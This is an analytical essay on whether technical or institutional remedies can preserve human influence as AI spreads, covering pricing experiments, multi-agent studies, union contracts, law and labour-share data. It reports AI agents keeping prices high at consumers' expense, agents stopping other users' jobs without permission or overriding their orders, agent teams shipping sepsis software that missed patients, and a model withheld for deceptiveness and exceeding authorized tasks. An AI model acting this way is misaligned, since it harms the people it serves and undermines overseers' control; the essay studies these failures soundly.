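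Language models remove the problem of slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and showed it recent prices and its own sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both instructions tested. One instruction brought profits close to the monopoly level. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more. The newer GPT-5.2 also kept prices high.

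How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and revised their plans every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. A design remedy therefore exists, but the seller chooses the set-up and may well prefer the one that keeps prices high. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a firm uses a model, as well as the model and its instructions.

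Shoppers influence firms partly by taking their business elsewhere. Higher prices alone do not take away that influence, but it works less well if every seller's program responds immediately to a price cut. The experiments also bear on Duvenaud's question about whether collective problems become easier once everyone has capable AI. The agents did solve the sellers' collective problem of keeping prices high, at the expense of people who had no agent in the market. Neither the developers nor the simulated sellers had asked for high prices, though real sellers who profited from them would have little reason to object.

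### People arranged the data sharing at RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, faced similar accusations. The US government's complaint, which Common Dreams quotes, alleged that competing landlords had agreed to give RealPage private information about their rents and leases, which the software then used in its recommendations. If the allegation is true, this case differs in that people made the arrangement and the software helped them carry it out.

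Renters also sued. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, November 2026) reported that a federal court had approved their settlement. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

RealPage settled with the federal government separately in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, which the law firm Fenwick describes in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, the software may base its live recommendations only on a landlord's own data and public information. This institutional remedy forces a change of design. It addresses the data sharing but would not have stopped the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which saw only their own results and the prices on offer. Those agents also had no agreement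 that a prosecutor could find. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software independently does not break competition law in most countries.

### When every person has an agent

Greenblatt hopes that a loyal and capable AI representative for each person would prevent most of the problem. Such representatives would often have to deal with one another. In *Worse Together* (October 2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen tested what happens when they do, using five models and 77 scenarios in which 4 to 52 people needed something scarce. They compared one agent acting for everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent.

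In the four types of scenario, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers wanted their code included before a release deadline, patients with urgent needs contacted a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends or travellers ordered food or booked trips. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
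|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget: share of the best possible value** | 64% | 30% |
| **Code release: share of the best possible value** | 92% | 81% |
| **Clinic: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked** | 84% | 71% |

In the food and travel scenarios, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

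The reasons varied. As the number of researchers sharing a budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission several times per run, though Opus 5 never did. In the food and travel scenarios, an agent often completed the order before reading a message already sent to it. In 65 to 77 percent of runs, at least one agent changed an order against another user's request.

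Simple changes helped a great deal. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's team from about 71 to 95 percent, well above the single agent's result. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed food and travel runs, 46 percent succeeded without any change, and 73 percent succeeded when the software made the agent read its messages before paying. In the budget scenarios, teams with a lead agent told to put the most valuable work first beat the leaderless teams at every size.

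This weakens Greenblatt's hope without refuting it. People would need shared rules or a trusted coordinator as well as loyal agents, and someone would have to choose the coordinator's goal. A lead agent that ranks jobs by value takes influence away from the person whose job comes last. The study scored outcomes for the group, so a low score could sometimes mean agents had defended their own users too well. That cannot explain the clinic results, where Sonnet 5's agents often offered their own urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice when they could have booked an appointment. Perfectly faithful agents would probably have done better, but they would still have faced the same shortage, and *Worse Together* cannot show how well they would have handled it.

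### When nobody in the team is responsible

This kind of failure can happen without competing interests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine that used the same model and shared one goal. One task was to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

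Nobody could meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, so the average cost could not fall below

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to choose how many cases to miss in order to save money. When Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, worked in teams, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

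In each team, a manager divided the software into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, so they often failed to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave the helping to someone else. Across all the models, single agents outscored teams by an average of 24 points on the sepsis task. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

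That calculation cannot prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, and it explained much less of the difference in the news task. Changing how the teams were organized gave more persuasive evidence. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and giving one agent the authority to fix any part of it. With this change, teams did as well as single agents on the sepsis task.

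A company could adopt this remedy without retraining its models, changing its owners or getting competitors to agree. But it would first have to know that it had a problem, and tests of a single agent might not reveal one. The study covered only Claude models, so teams of agents built on other developers' models may behave differently.

### Whether the pursuit of growth causes the race

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace competition between AI companies to the economy as a whole. They belong to the post-growth movement, which wants rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits rather than GDP growth. They argue that the economy rewards AI companies for putting profit and speed before safety. They also argue that AI built in such an economy will learn to pursue endless growth too, and that a superintelligent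 system might come to treat people as resources for its own expansion. On this view, societies must align the economy with human wellbeing before they can align AI with it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an AI will pursue growth because the economy does. Developers do not train models to raise GDP. Commercial pressure can affect training, and may have done so when OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for pleasing its users, but that produced flattery rather than a drive to expand.

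O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger case when they blame competition between companies for unsafe development. They propose turning the main AI laboratories into non-profit organizations under collective ownership and limiting the energy or computing power that data centres use. But the two lenders fell into a trap in a market that was not growing, because each could lose business to the other. Two non-profit laboratories could fall into the same trap if both wanted the most users or wanted to be first.

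State-directed developers may race too. O'Neill and colleagues see a strong argument for nationalizing AI development, and quote the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compares leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Governments built the atomic bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union then raced to build tens of thousands more, even though the Soviet government had no shareholders to satisfy. Apertus suggests that a public developer doesn't have to race, but one whose government feared falling behind a rival power probably would.

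O'Neill and colleagues also suggest an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This answers the objection better because it would put the rivals under common ownership, like the two lenders. But the leading countries would all have to join, and each would have a reason to keep a secret project. A limit on computing power would work more like the legal penalty, and a country that ignored it would gain an advantage over those that complied.

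### Whether AI companies can hold back

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause gives some idea of how strong the pressure on AI companies is. Critics held the decision against the company in a November statement, which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do is like a lender that promises to keep review and accept $22 million. Anthropic dropped the commitments even though it has a legal duty to consider the public benefit.

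The decision fits the idea of a competition trap, but it doesn't show why the company made it. A company might abandon such a promise because it fears losing customers, or because it thinks pausing alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. In either case, the company would have much less reason to abandon the promise if an agreement bound its rivals as well.

Competition does not always override caution, however. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, while its rivals carried on. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

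OpenAI may have sacrificed fairly little by holding the model back. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and customers have good reason to avoid a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Similarly, if a lender's own mistakes cost it $25 million instead of $8 million, it would lose $5 million by dropping review, so it would keep review without any outside pressure. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that a company can hold back a product that might harm its own customers. It is much weaker evidence that a company can hold back a model that does exactly what employers want and leaves their workers without bargaining power, because that model could pass the same tests.

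## Whether law and organizing still work when labour is not needed

A company that would not hold back a profitable model voluntarily might do so under pressure. Workers can strike, voters can elect a government that regulates AI, and people who suffer harm can sue. These methods have often worked, but always in economies that needed people's labour. Critics of institutional remedies argue that AI removes the source of their strength:

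1. Strikes, votes and regulation restrain powerful actors because those actors depend on people for work, taxes and obedience.
2. AI ends that dependence.
3. These remedies therefore weaken as AI replaces people, just when people need them more.

Drago and Laine accept much of this. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they call for stronger democratic institutions but warn that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable", because people may lose their economic importance before the political work is finished.

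### How fast leverage disappears

The argument is strongest for strikes. Suppose a port does $2 million of business a day, and its workers make a demand that would cost it $12 million. They can afford to strike for ten days. If a strike stops a share f of the business, it costs the port f × $20 million, so giving in is cheaper only if

f × 20 > 12, which is the same as f > 0.6.

Workers can lose their leverage well before they lose their jobs. Suppose a strike would cost a port $20 million because it cannot operate without its workers, and that this is enough to make it concede. Once machines can keep half the business going, the same strike costs $10 million, which is too little to make the port concede, even though people still do half the work.

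It can also outlast most of the jobs. If a port has replaced 990 of its 1,000 workers but no container moves without the other ten, f is still 1. Those ten could win a lot for themselves, though they might not use their position to help the 990.

The power of a vote depends less directly on work than the power of a strike does, as pensioners' influence in elections suggests. Voters could keep their influence for years after strikers had lost theirs, if people still counted the ballots and staffed the army.

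For regulation to serve citizens, they must be able to influence the government, and the government must be able to control companies. AI need not weaken the government's control, and a government with AI inspectors might supervise companies more closely than any does now. The danger is that citizens would lose their influence over the government, and that strict regulation would continue but no longer serve them.

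### Why owners might refuse a better design

Design remedies face a similar objection. A safer or more loyal system protects nobody until someone uses it, and the owner usually decides which system to use. If a design preserves other people's influence by reducing the owner's profit or control, the owner has a reason to reject it. Some managers rejected record-playback, for example, because it left machinists in charge.

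Drago and Laine's own technical proposal faces this difficulty. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, such as tools and advisers, instead of agents that do whole jobs. Employers would then need people for longer, which would give voters and unions more time to act. Drago and Laine expect a much worse outcome if a society recognizes the problem and then automates fully within one election cycle. But they accept that agents may be more competitive in the long run, and an employer who expects to save money with an agent has little reason to buy a tool instead.

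A government could require the better design, and faithful AI could help citizens organize to demand it. These replies defend the technical remedy by relying on the political one, and vice versa.

Neither objection shows where the root of the problem lies. The main cause of people's loss of influence could be ownership, even if voters had become too weak to change it, or design, even if no owner would pay for a better one. The objections do help decide who must act and when. Workers and voters need to act while others still depend on them, and anyone proposing a new design needs to explain why an owner would adopt it.

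### What American dockworkers won

About 20,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024, their first coastwide strike since 1977. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, employers wanted automated equipment partly to make such strikes less effective. In terms of the example above, they were trying to lower f.

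The dockworkers' union (the International Longshoremen's Association) and the employers' alliance (USMX) then agreed on a six-year contract. Under USMX's *Master Contract*, employers may not build terminals "devoid of human interaction" or use AI for clerical work before October 2030. For most other new technology, an employer must negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues, after which an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can delay partial automation and influence how many people work with it, but cannot veto it.

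The rules on yard cranes protect the union's leverage as well as its members' jobs, because the cranes stop if the operators walk out. Employers may install new remotely operated cranes, but a union member must control how each crane moves cargo. A terminal serving ships and trucks at the same time needs at least one operator per crane.

If an auditor chosen by both sides finds that an employer has broken the technology rules, the employer must pay $10,000 a day. That is $3.65 million a year, about what 34 full-time dockworkers earn at the current top basic rate of $54 an hour. An employer whose machines replaced 100 people might be able to afford the penalty. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold its labour, but that threat is effective only while the port still needs the labour.

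Automation has continued within these limits. Labor Notes reported that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-autonomous cranes to its existing 116. After a court dismissed a lawsuit, MGN reported that the port authority was expected to continue introducing automated equipment. The employers argue that automation can create work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing modern cranes, with an equal increase in hours worked. The employers chose this example during a labour dispute, and it would offer little reassurance to workers at a port where trade was not growing.

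West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, and their contract forbids it from interfering with employers' right to use labour-saving devices, according to PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025). Fully autonomous cranes already operate on the West Coast. Employers on both coasts could buy similar machines, so the contracts probably explain much of the difference in automation between the coasts.

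### Writers and actors

Hollywood's screenwriters won their first AI rules in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. The Writers Guild of America's guide *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must tell her if it gives her material that AI produced. If it hires her to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay, it cannot pay her the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the first writer.

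The writers kept these protections in their 2026 contract. Studios must now also notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss payment but is not guaranteed any. The guild announced that 90 percent of those voting had approved the contract (WGA, 2026).

The contract governs how a studio treats a writer it hires, but it cannot make the studio hire her. The WGA acknowledges that the industry has shrunk and offers fewer jobs, though it doesn't blame AI. The guild has also turned to courts and legislatures. In October 2026, it joined other unions in supporting The New York Times' copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

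Screen actors bargained in 2026 over synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that do not copy a particular actor. Observers expected the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, to demand that any production using one pay the amount an actor would have earned into a fund. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios would not accept this. They agreed instead to use a synthetic performer in place of a union member only if it brings "significant additional value". A producer must notify the union and bargain with it, and the union can ask an arbitrator for damages greater than an actor's pay.

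The two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the uncertainty will deter producers. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a production would have to fit into its schedule. Deterrence is plausible while synthetic performers are a novelty, but if they became much cheaper than actors, a studio could accept a month's delay and the loss of some cases.

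SAG-AFTRA members approved the agreement with 91 percent of the vote, but only 19 percent of them voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The result shows little opposition, but it is weak evidence that most actors would strike to defend the new rules.

### Hyundai's workers struck before the robots arrived

In South Korea, Hyundai plans to deploy its humanoid robot Atlas in factories from 2028. In January, Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reported that the plan had pushed the company's shares to record highs and that the union would not allow a single robot in without an agreement. In July the workers began a partial strike, the first in the global car industry over humanoid robots, according to Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026). They were also in dispute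 over pay and bonuses.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) quotes the union's demand that the Atlas robot not enter the production line without workers' prior consent. humanoid.guide's *Hyundai Atlas strike puts humanoid deployment into labor talks* reports that the union also wanted fixed salaries instead of hourly wages and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60. Fixed salaries would protect workers whose hours fell because a robot took over part of their job. Industry estimates put the possible loss from the strike at about 5,000 vehicles and $134 million in sales.

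The unions' timing makes sense if they are going to lose their leverage. Hyundai's workers could stop production in 2026 because no robot could yet do their jobs. In the United States, the dockworkers' and screenwriters' contracts expire in 2030, and those unions will have to defend their AI rules with whatever leverage they have then.

### Worker seats on German boards

A seat on a company's board could give workers influence without a strike. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, studied a German rule that reserved a third of the seats for workers. A reform removed the rule for stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones, so the researchers could compare companies founded just before and just after that date.

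Worker representation increased investment. Companies with worker directors had more capital, in total and per worker, and outsourced less. They did not pay higher wages than other firms or give workers more of the profits. These results contradict the fear that worker directors scare off investment, and they give little reason to expect such directors to resist machines, although machines in the period studied usually needed operators.

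Seats on company boards can preserve some of workers' leverage even if they could no longer win a strike, because worker directors can still vote. But with a third of the votes, they cannot block a plan that the other directors support. In Germany, workers can generally elect a third of a company's board only if it has more than 500 employees, so a company that automated enough jobs could lose its worker directors. A law meant for a fully automated economy would have to give the seats to someone else, such as residents or customers.

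### When redistribution shifts the burden

If organizing fails to protect wages, the government could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the state instead of the economy, which would give the state economic leverage over them. It could, for example, discourage protests by suspending payments to people who attend them. This pressure would be harder to escape than a bad employer, because most people cannot easily move to another country.

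Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern in culture. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, officials have to decide which content is acceptable, which gives them power over how citizens understand the world. Giving voters more direct control over the state would reduce that danger but make the state more vulnerable to whoever or whatever shapes voters' opinions.

Although this is a good argument against relying on redistribution alone, it is a poor reason to reject redistribution. Without payments, people who had no wages would be destitute, and they would have no more influence over the state than they would with payments. Officials would find it harder to threaten to withhold a payment that was universal and automatic, especially if independent courts enforced it. The amount could still be cut, as Alaska's dividend shows.

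### Whether rights outlast the power that won them

Supporters of institutional remedies can answer that people need less leverage to keep a right than to win one. If so, workers could use the leverage they have now to win protections that last after employers stop needing their labour. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly see the franchise as a way of making redistribution last after the threat of revolt had passed.

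Pensions provide some evidence that welfare programmes can outlast the power of organized labour. In *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that these programmes had survived the decline of the unions that helped create them because their recipients had become a powerful group themselves. British trade unions lost over a third of their members between 1979 and the late 1990s, but no government abolished the state pension.

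But the pension did fall relative to earnings. From 1980 the government raised it in line with prices instead of average earnings, and over the next three decades the basic pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth, though pensioners kept their right to it. Their votes still mattered, and a later government restored the link to earnings from 2011.

The dockworkers have a similar right. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty of a dollar a ton on certain containers to compensate for the work that containers eliminated. USMX's contract still requires it, but a dollar now buys less than a tenth of what it did in 1960. Larger volumes of cargo and further royalties have made up some of the difference. The workers kept the power to strike, so we cannot tell from their case whether the royalty would have survived without that power.

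The history of voting rights is less reassuring. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibited states from denying men the vote because of their race, and federal troops helped enforce it in the South. After the troops withdrew, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to keep Black citizens from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. The amendment remained in force, but in much of the South it had little effect until the 1960s.

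Southern landowners needed Black workers throughout this period, but that did not protect Black southerners' right to vote. British pensioners could punish a government at the next election, whereas Black southerners had lost their outside enforcers and then the vote they needed to defend themselves. Rights won now are likely to last longer if people also keep some means of enforcing them. A constitutional right to an income would be weak if the government controlled the courts and an obedient robot police force. It would be much stronger alongside fair elections and a rule that several independent officials must approve the use of force.

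### The law in late 2026

The main federal measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

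Outside auditors could help with the adoption objection, because a company that has promised to accept checks finds it harder to ignore a known flaw. But these promises are voluntary, and companies could abandon them as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. Checks on internal controls would also do little about AI replacing human labour.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

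Courts are attractive to people who are losing economic leverage because a lawsuit needs far fewer people than a strike, and judges do not consider whether the economy needs the plaintiffs. The suit is still unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law must show that they have lost money or property, while the danger the companies' leaders describe is mostly in the future. A gradual loss of influence would be even harder to fit into such a claim, because no single company takes it from any particular person.

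The European Union has binding rules, but it has postponed some of the most relevant ones. Its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, including many that employers use to hire and manage workers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in July delayed the duties for one group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and for the other by a year, to August 2, 2028.

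*AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) argues that corporate lobbying has led policymakers, including those behind the AI Act, to put growth and innovation before justice and collective welfare. The delay to the Act fits this argument but does not prove it, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. Ericson and colleagues propose democratic control over the infrastructure of AI. They would have to win it through a political system that they believe business has captured, so their proposal is especially vulnerable if people lose their leverage.

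### How much time institutions have

The vanishing-leverage argument is most worrying if AI replaces people quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on those capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

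If they are right, employers will keep needing many workers for years after AI could technically do their jobs, because firms have to reorganize, settle who is liable for mistakes and win customers' trust. That would give people time to secure lasting rights through unions and legislatures, and the longer transition will help them only if they do. But legislatures are organizations too and can also be slow, as the European delay shows.

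*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is more pessimistic. Sahoo argues that governments devote their money and experts to visible crises, hand more decisions to AI to save time, and gradually lose the people who could challenge those decisions. In the simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

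These figures come from a simplified model, so they are not a forecast for any real government. The mechanism is still plausible, because an appeals office is useless if nobody there understands the decisions it reviews. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protecting the budgets of long-term institutions and requiring people to deliberate over some important decisions themselves, even when AI would be faster. A legislature could adopt both while it still had enough experienced staff to make them work.

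Some groups of workers may also lose their leverage sooner than others. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, programmers and bookkeepers could lose their leverage well before social workers or managers do, and a union that waited for a general crisis would act too late to help some of its members.

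## Observations that would favour design remedies or institutional ones

A union that must act while employers still need its members can't wait for agreement on whether the problem is technical or political-economic, but it can ask which evidence would favour one remedy over another. Much of the evidence people cite doesn't help, because it fits both accounts about equally well.

### When an observation favours one account

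An observation favours one account over its rival only if it is more likely under that account. If 90 percent of guilty suspects look nervous in an interview, but 85 percent of innocent ones do too, a detective learns very little from a suspect's nervousness.

Suppose an economist thinks the two accounts are equally likely and, for simplicity, that one of them is right. She then learns that workers' share of national income has fallen. If owners' interests are the main problem, she would have given such a fall a 90 percent chance, because owners would be keeping more of the gains. If the behaviour of AI systems is the main problem, she would still have given it 85 percent, because firms would be replacing workers with AI whether or not it behaved well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the political-economic account becomes

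(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.51.

The news has moved her from 50 percent to 51. Now suppose she learns instead that AI systems have become faithful to their users, according to tests she trusts, and that most people's influence has kept falling for ten years anyway. She would have given this a 60 percent chance under the political-economic account but only 15 percent under the technical one:

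(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.80.

These percentages are invented, but the result depends only on the ratio between them, which is less than 1.06 in the first case and 4 in the second. More evidence of the first kind would help little. Ten independent observations like it would raise the probability to only 64 percent, and ten quarters of the same downward trend would raise it less because they are not independent.

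Both accounts may also be right, as in the earlier thought experiment where people needed both faithful AI and broad ownership. The economist's 80 percent might then mean only that broad ownership is still missing, and she would be wrong to conclude that faithful AI had never mattered.

### The falling labour share

American workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

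The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a second official measure, which gives a different number and covers only businesses outside farming. Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026) explains that this measure divides labour compensation by the value those businesses add, and that the series begins in 1947.

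Someone who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that workers had lost more than three points in three months. News reports make this mistake easy. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, called the bureau's figure a share of GDP, while Phillips (2026) headlined a report on the same series *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

The measures also treat self-employed people differently. The bureau's measure includes an estimate of how much of their income is payment for their work, whereas the 49.6 percent figure includes only employees' pay. If a plumber leaves her firm and earns the same amount working for herself, the 49.6 percent figure falls even though she is no worse off.

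Both measures divide by income without subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and AI companies buy a lot of equipment that soon becomes obsolete. Suppose a country earns 100, of which 50 goes to workers and 15 to replacing old machines. Workers receive 50 percent of the total, or 59 percent of what remains after replacement. If income rises to 106 and the extra 6 all goes to replacing computer chips, workers' share of the total falls to 47 percent, even though their share of what remains is still 59 percent and the owners have gained nothing.

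Economists also disagree about who received the income that workers lost. Wossnig cites Matthew Rognlie, who attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share of income to housing and higher markups rather than to productive machinery. Wossnig says the evidence is mixed on whether AI has displaced workers across the whole economy.

More than half of the fall in labour's share to 52.8 percent happened before companies could buy anything like a modern chatbot, so today's AI cannot have caused most of the decline. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In the bureau's series, it was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby, and Phillips shows that it has mostly been between 54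 and 57 percent since 2010.

AI could still explain some of the recent decline. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. These figures imply that hourly pay rose about 2.9 percent, less than output per hour. Firms could produce this pattern by replacing staff with AI or by getting more output from the staff they had. Even if economists traced all of it to AI, that would show only that AI was replacing workers, which both accounts predict.

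### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose looking beyond the labour share by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how many people have close relationships with it. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

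Among the economic measures, only the labour share has a long official record. National accounts count an AI system's earnings as part of its owner's profits. The 2025 revision of the international standard for these accounts recommends listing AI separately within software investment. This will show how much firms spend on AI, but not how much of GDP it produces.

Decisions are harder to count because someone has to define who made them. A board that spends ten seconds approving an AI's plan has formally made the decision itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains one figure of roughly this kind. A list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. The figure covers a single company and counts tasks rather than major decisions.

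Unsupervised spending is easier to trace, because every payment has a record. But ordinary company accounts show who paid and how much, not whether a person approved the payment. Payment firms could label the transactions that AI agents start, though they would still need to know whether anyone had looked at those transactions.

None of these measures alone would distinguish the two accounts, since all of them should rise as AI spreads. A more useful measure might be how often people succeed when they try to reverse an AI's decision, and who succeeds. If executives succeed in 95 of 100 attempts and rejected loan applicants in 5, the system's owners can still control it and the problem looks political. If both groups succeed in only 10, even the owners lack control, which suggests a technical problem.

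### Six tests

The reversal rate is one way to approach the first of six tests on which the accounts make different predictions.

| Test | Technical account predicts | Political-economic account predicts | Reading in late 2026 | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Do owners and executives lose influence too?** | Yes | No, they gain | They appear to keep it | Titles can outlast control |
| **2. Does one model have different effects under different owners?** | Not very different | Yes | Yes for older machines, little evidence for AI | Owners set up the same model differently |
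| **3. Do different designs have different effects under one owner?** | Yes | Not on who holds power | Yes for individual users | Helping users may not change society |
| **4. Does influence recover as measured alignment improves?** | Yes | No | Nobody can tell | Models may recognize tests |
| **5. Do broader ownership or stronger worker rights change how a place uses AI?** | Not much | Yes | Probably, on American docks | Such places differ in other ways |
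| **6. Do firms adopt cheap design remedies voluntarily?** | Yes | Only if owners lose nothing by it | Mixed | Firms may be anticipating a law |

The first test could eventually be the most decisive, but it is too early to learn much from it. Anthropic's founders have secured half the vote on most questions, and executives still seem to control every large AI company. Both accounts are consistent with this at an early stage. It would be more informative if executives were still in charge after AI had been making most decisions for ten years, though researchers would have to check that those executives could do more than approve what the AI had written.

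The second test is fairly easy to run with models that anyone can download. A research institute could give the same model to a hundred clinics, half owned by investors and half by their staff, and compare how much say the nurses had a year later. The clinics would have to use the same settings and instructions because a different set-up can change how the same model behaves, as with the pricing agents. Staff-owned clinics may also attract different nurses, but the institute could reduce this problem by comparing each clinic with its own past.

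For the third test, the institute would give different models to clinics with the same owner. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of ChatGPT already shows that a design change can affect individual users within days. This is compatible with the political-economic account, according to which the owner decides which designs survive and would keep none that gives workers more power. An experiment in which researchers choose the design shows what the design can do, but not whether an owner would have picked it.

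The fifth test has the most evidence, although little of it concerns modern AI. Dockworkers' contracts differ between the East and West Coasts of the United States, and so does the amount of automation. The comparison is confounded because workers who are hard to replace tend to win strong contracts, and employers are slow to automate their jobs for the same reason.

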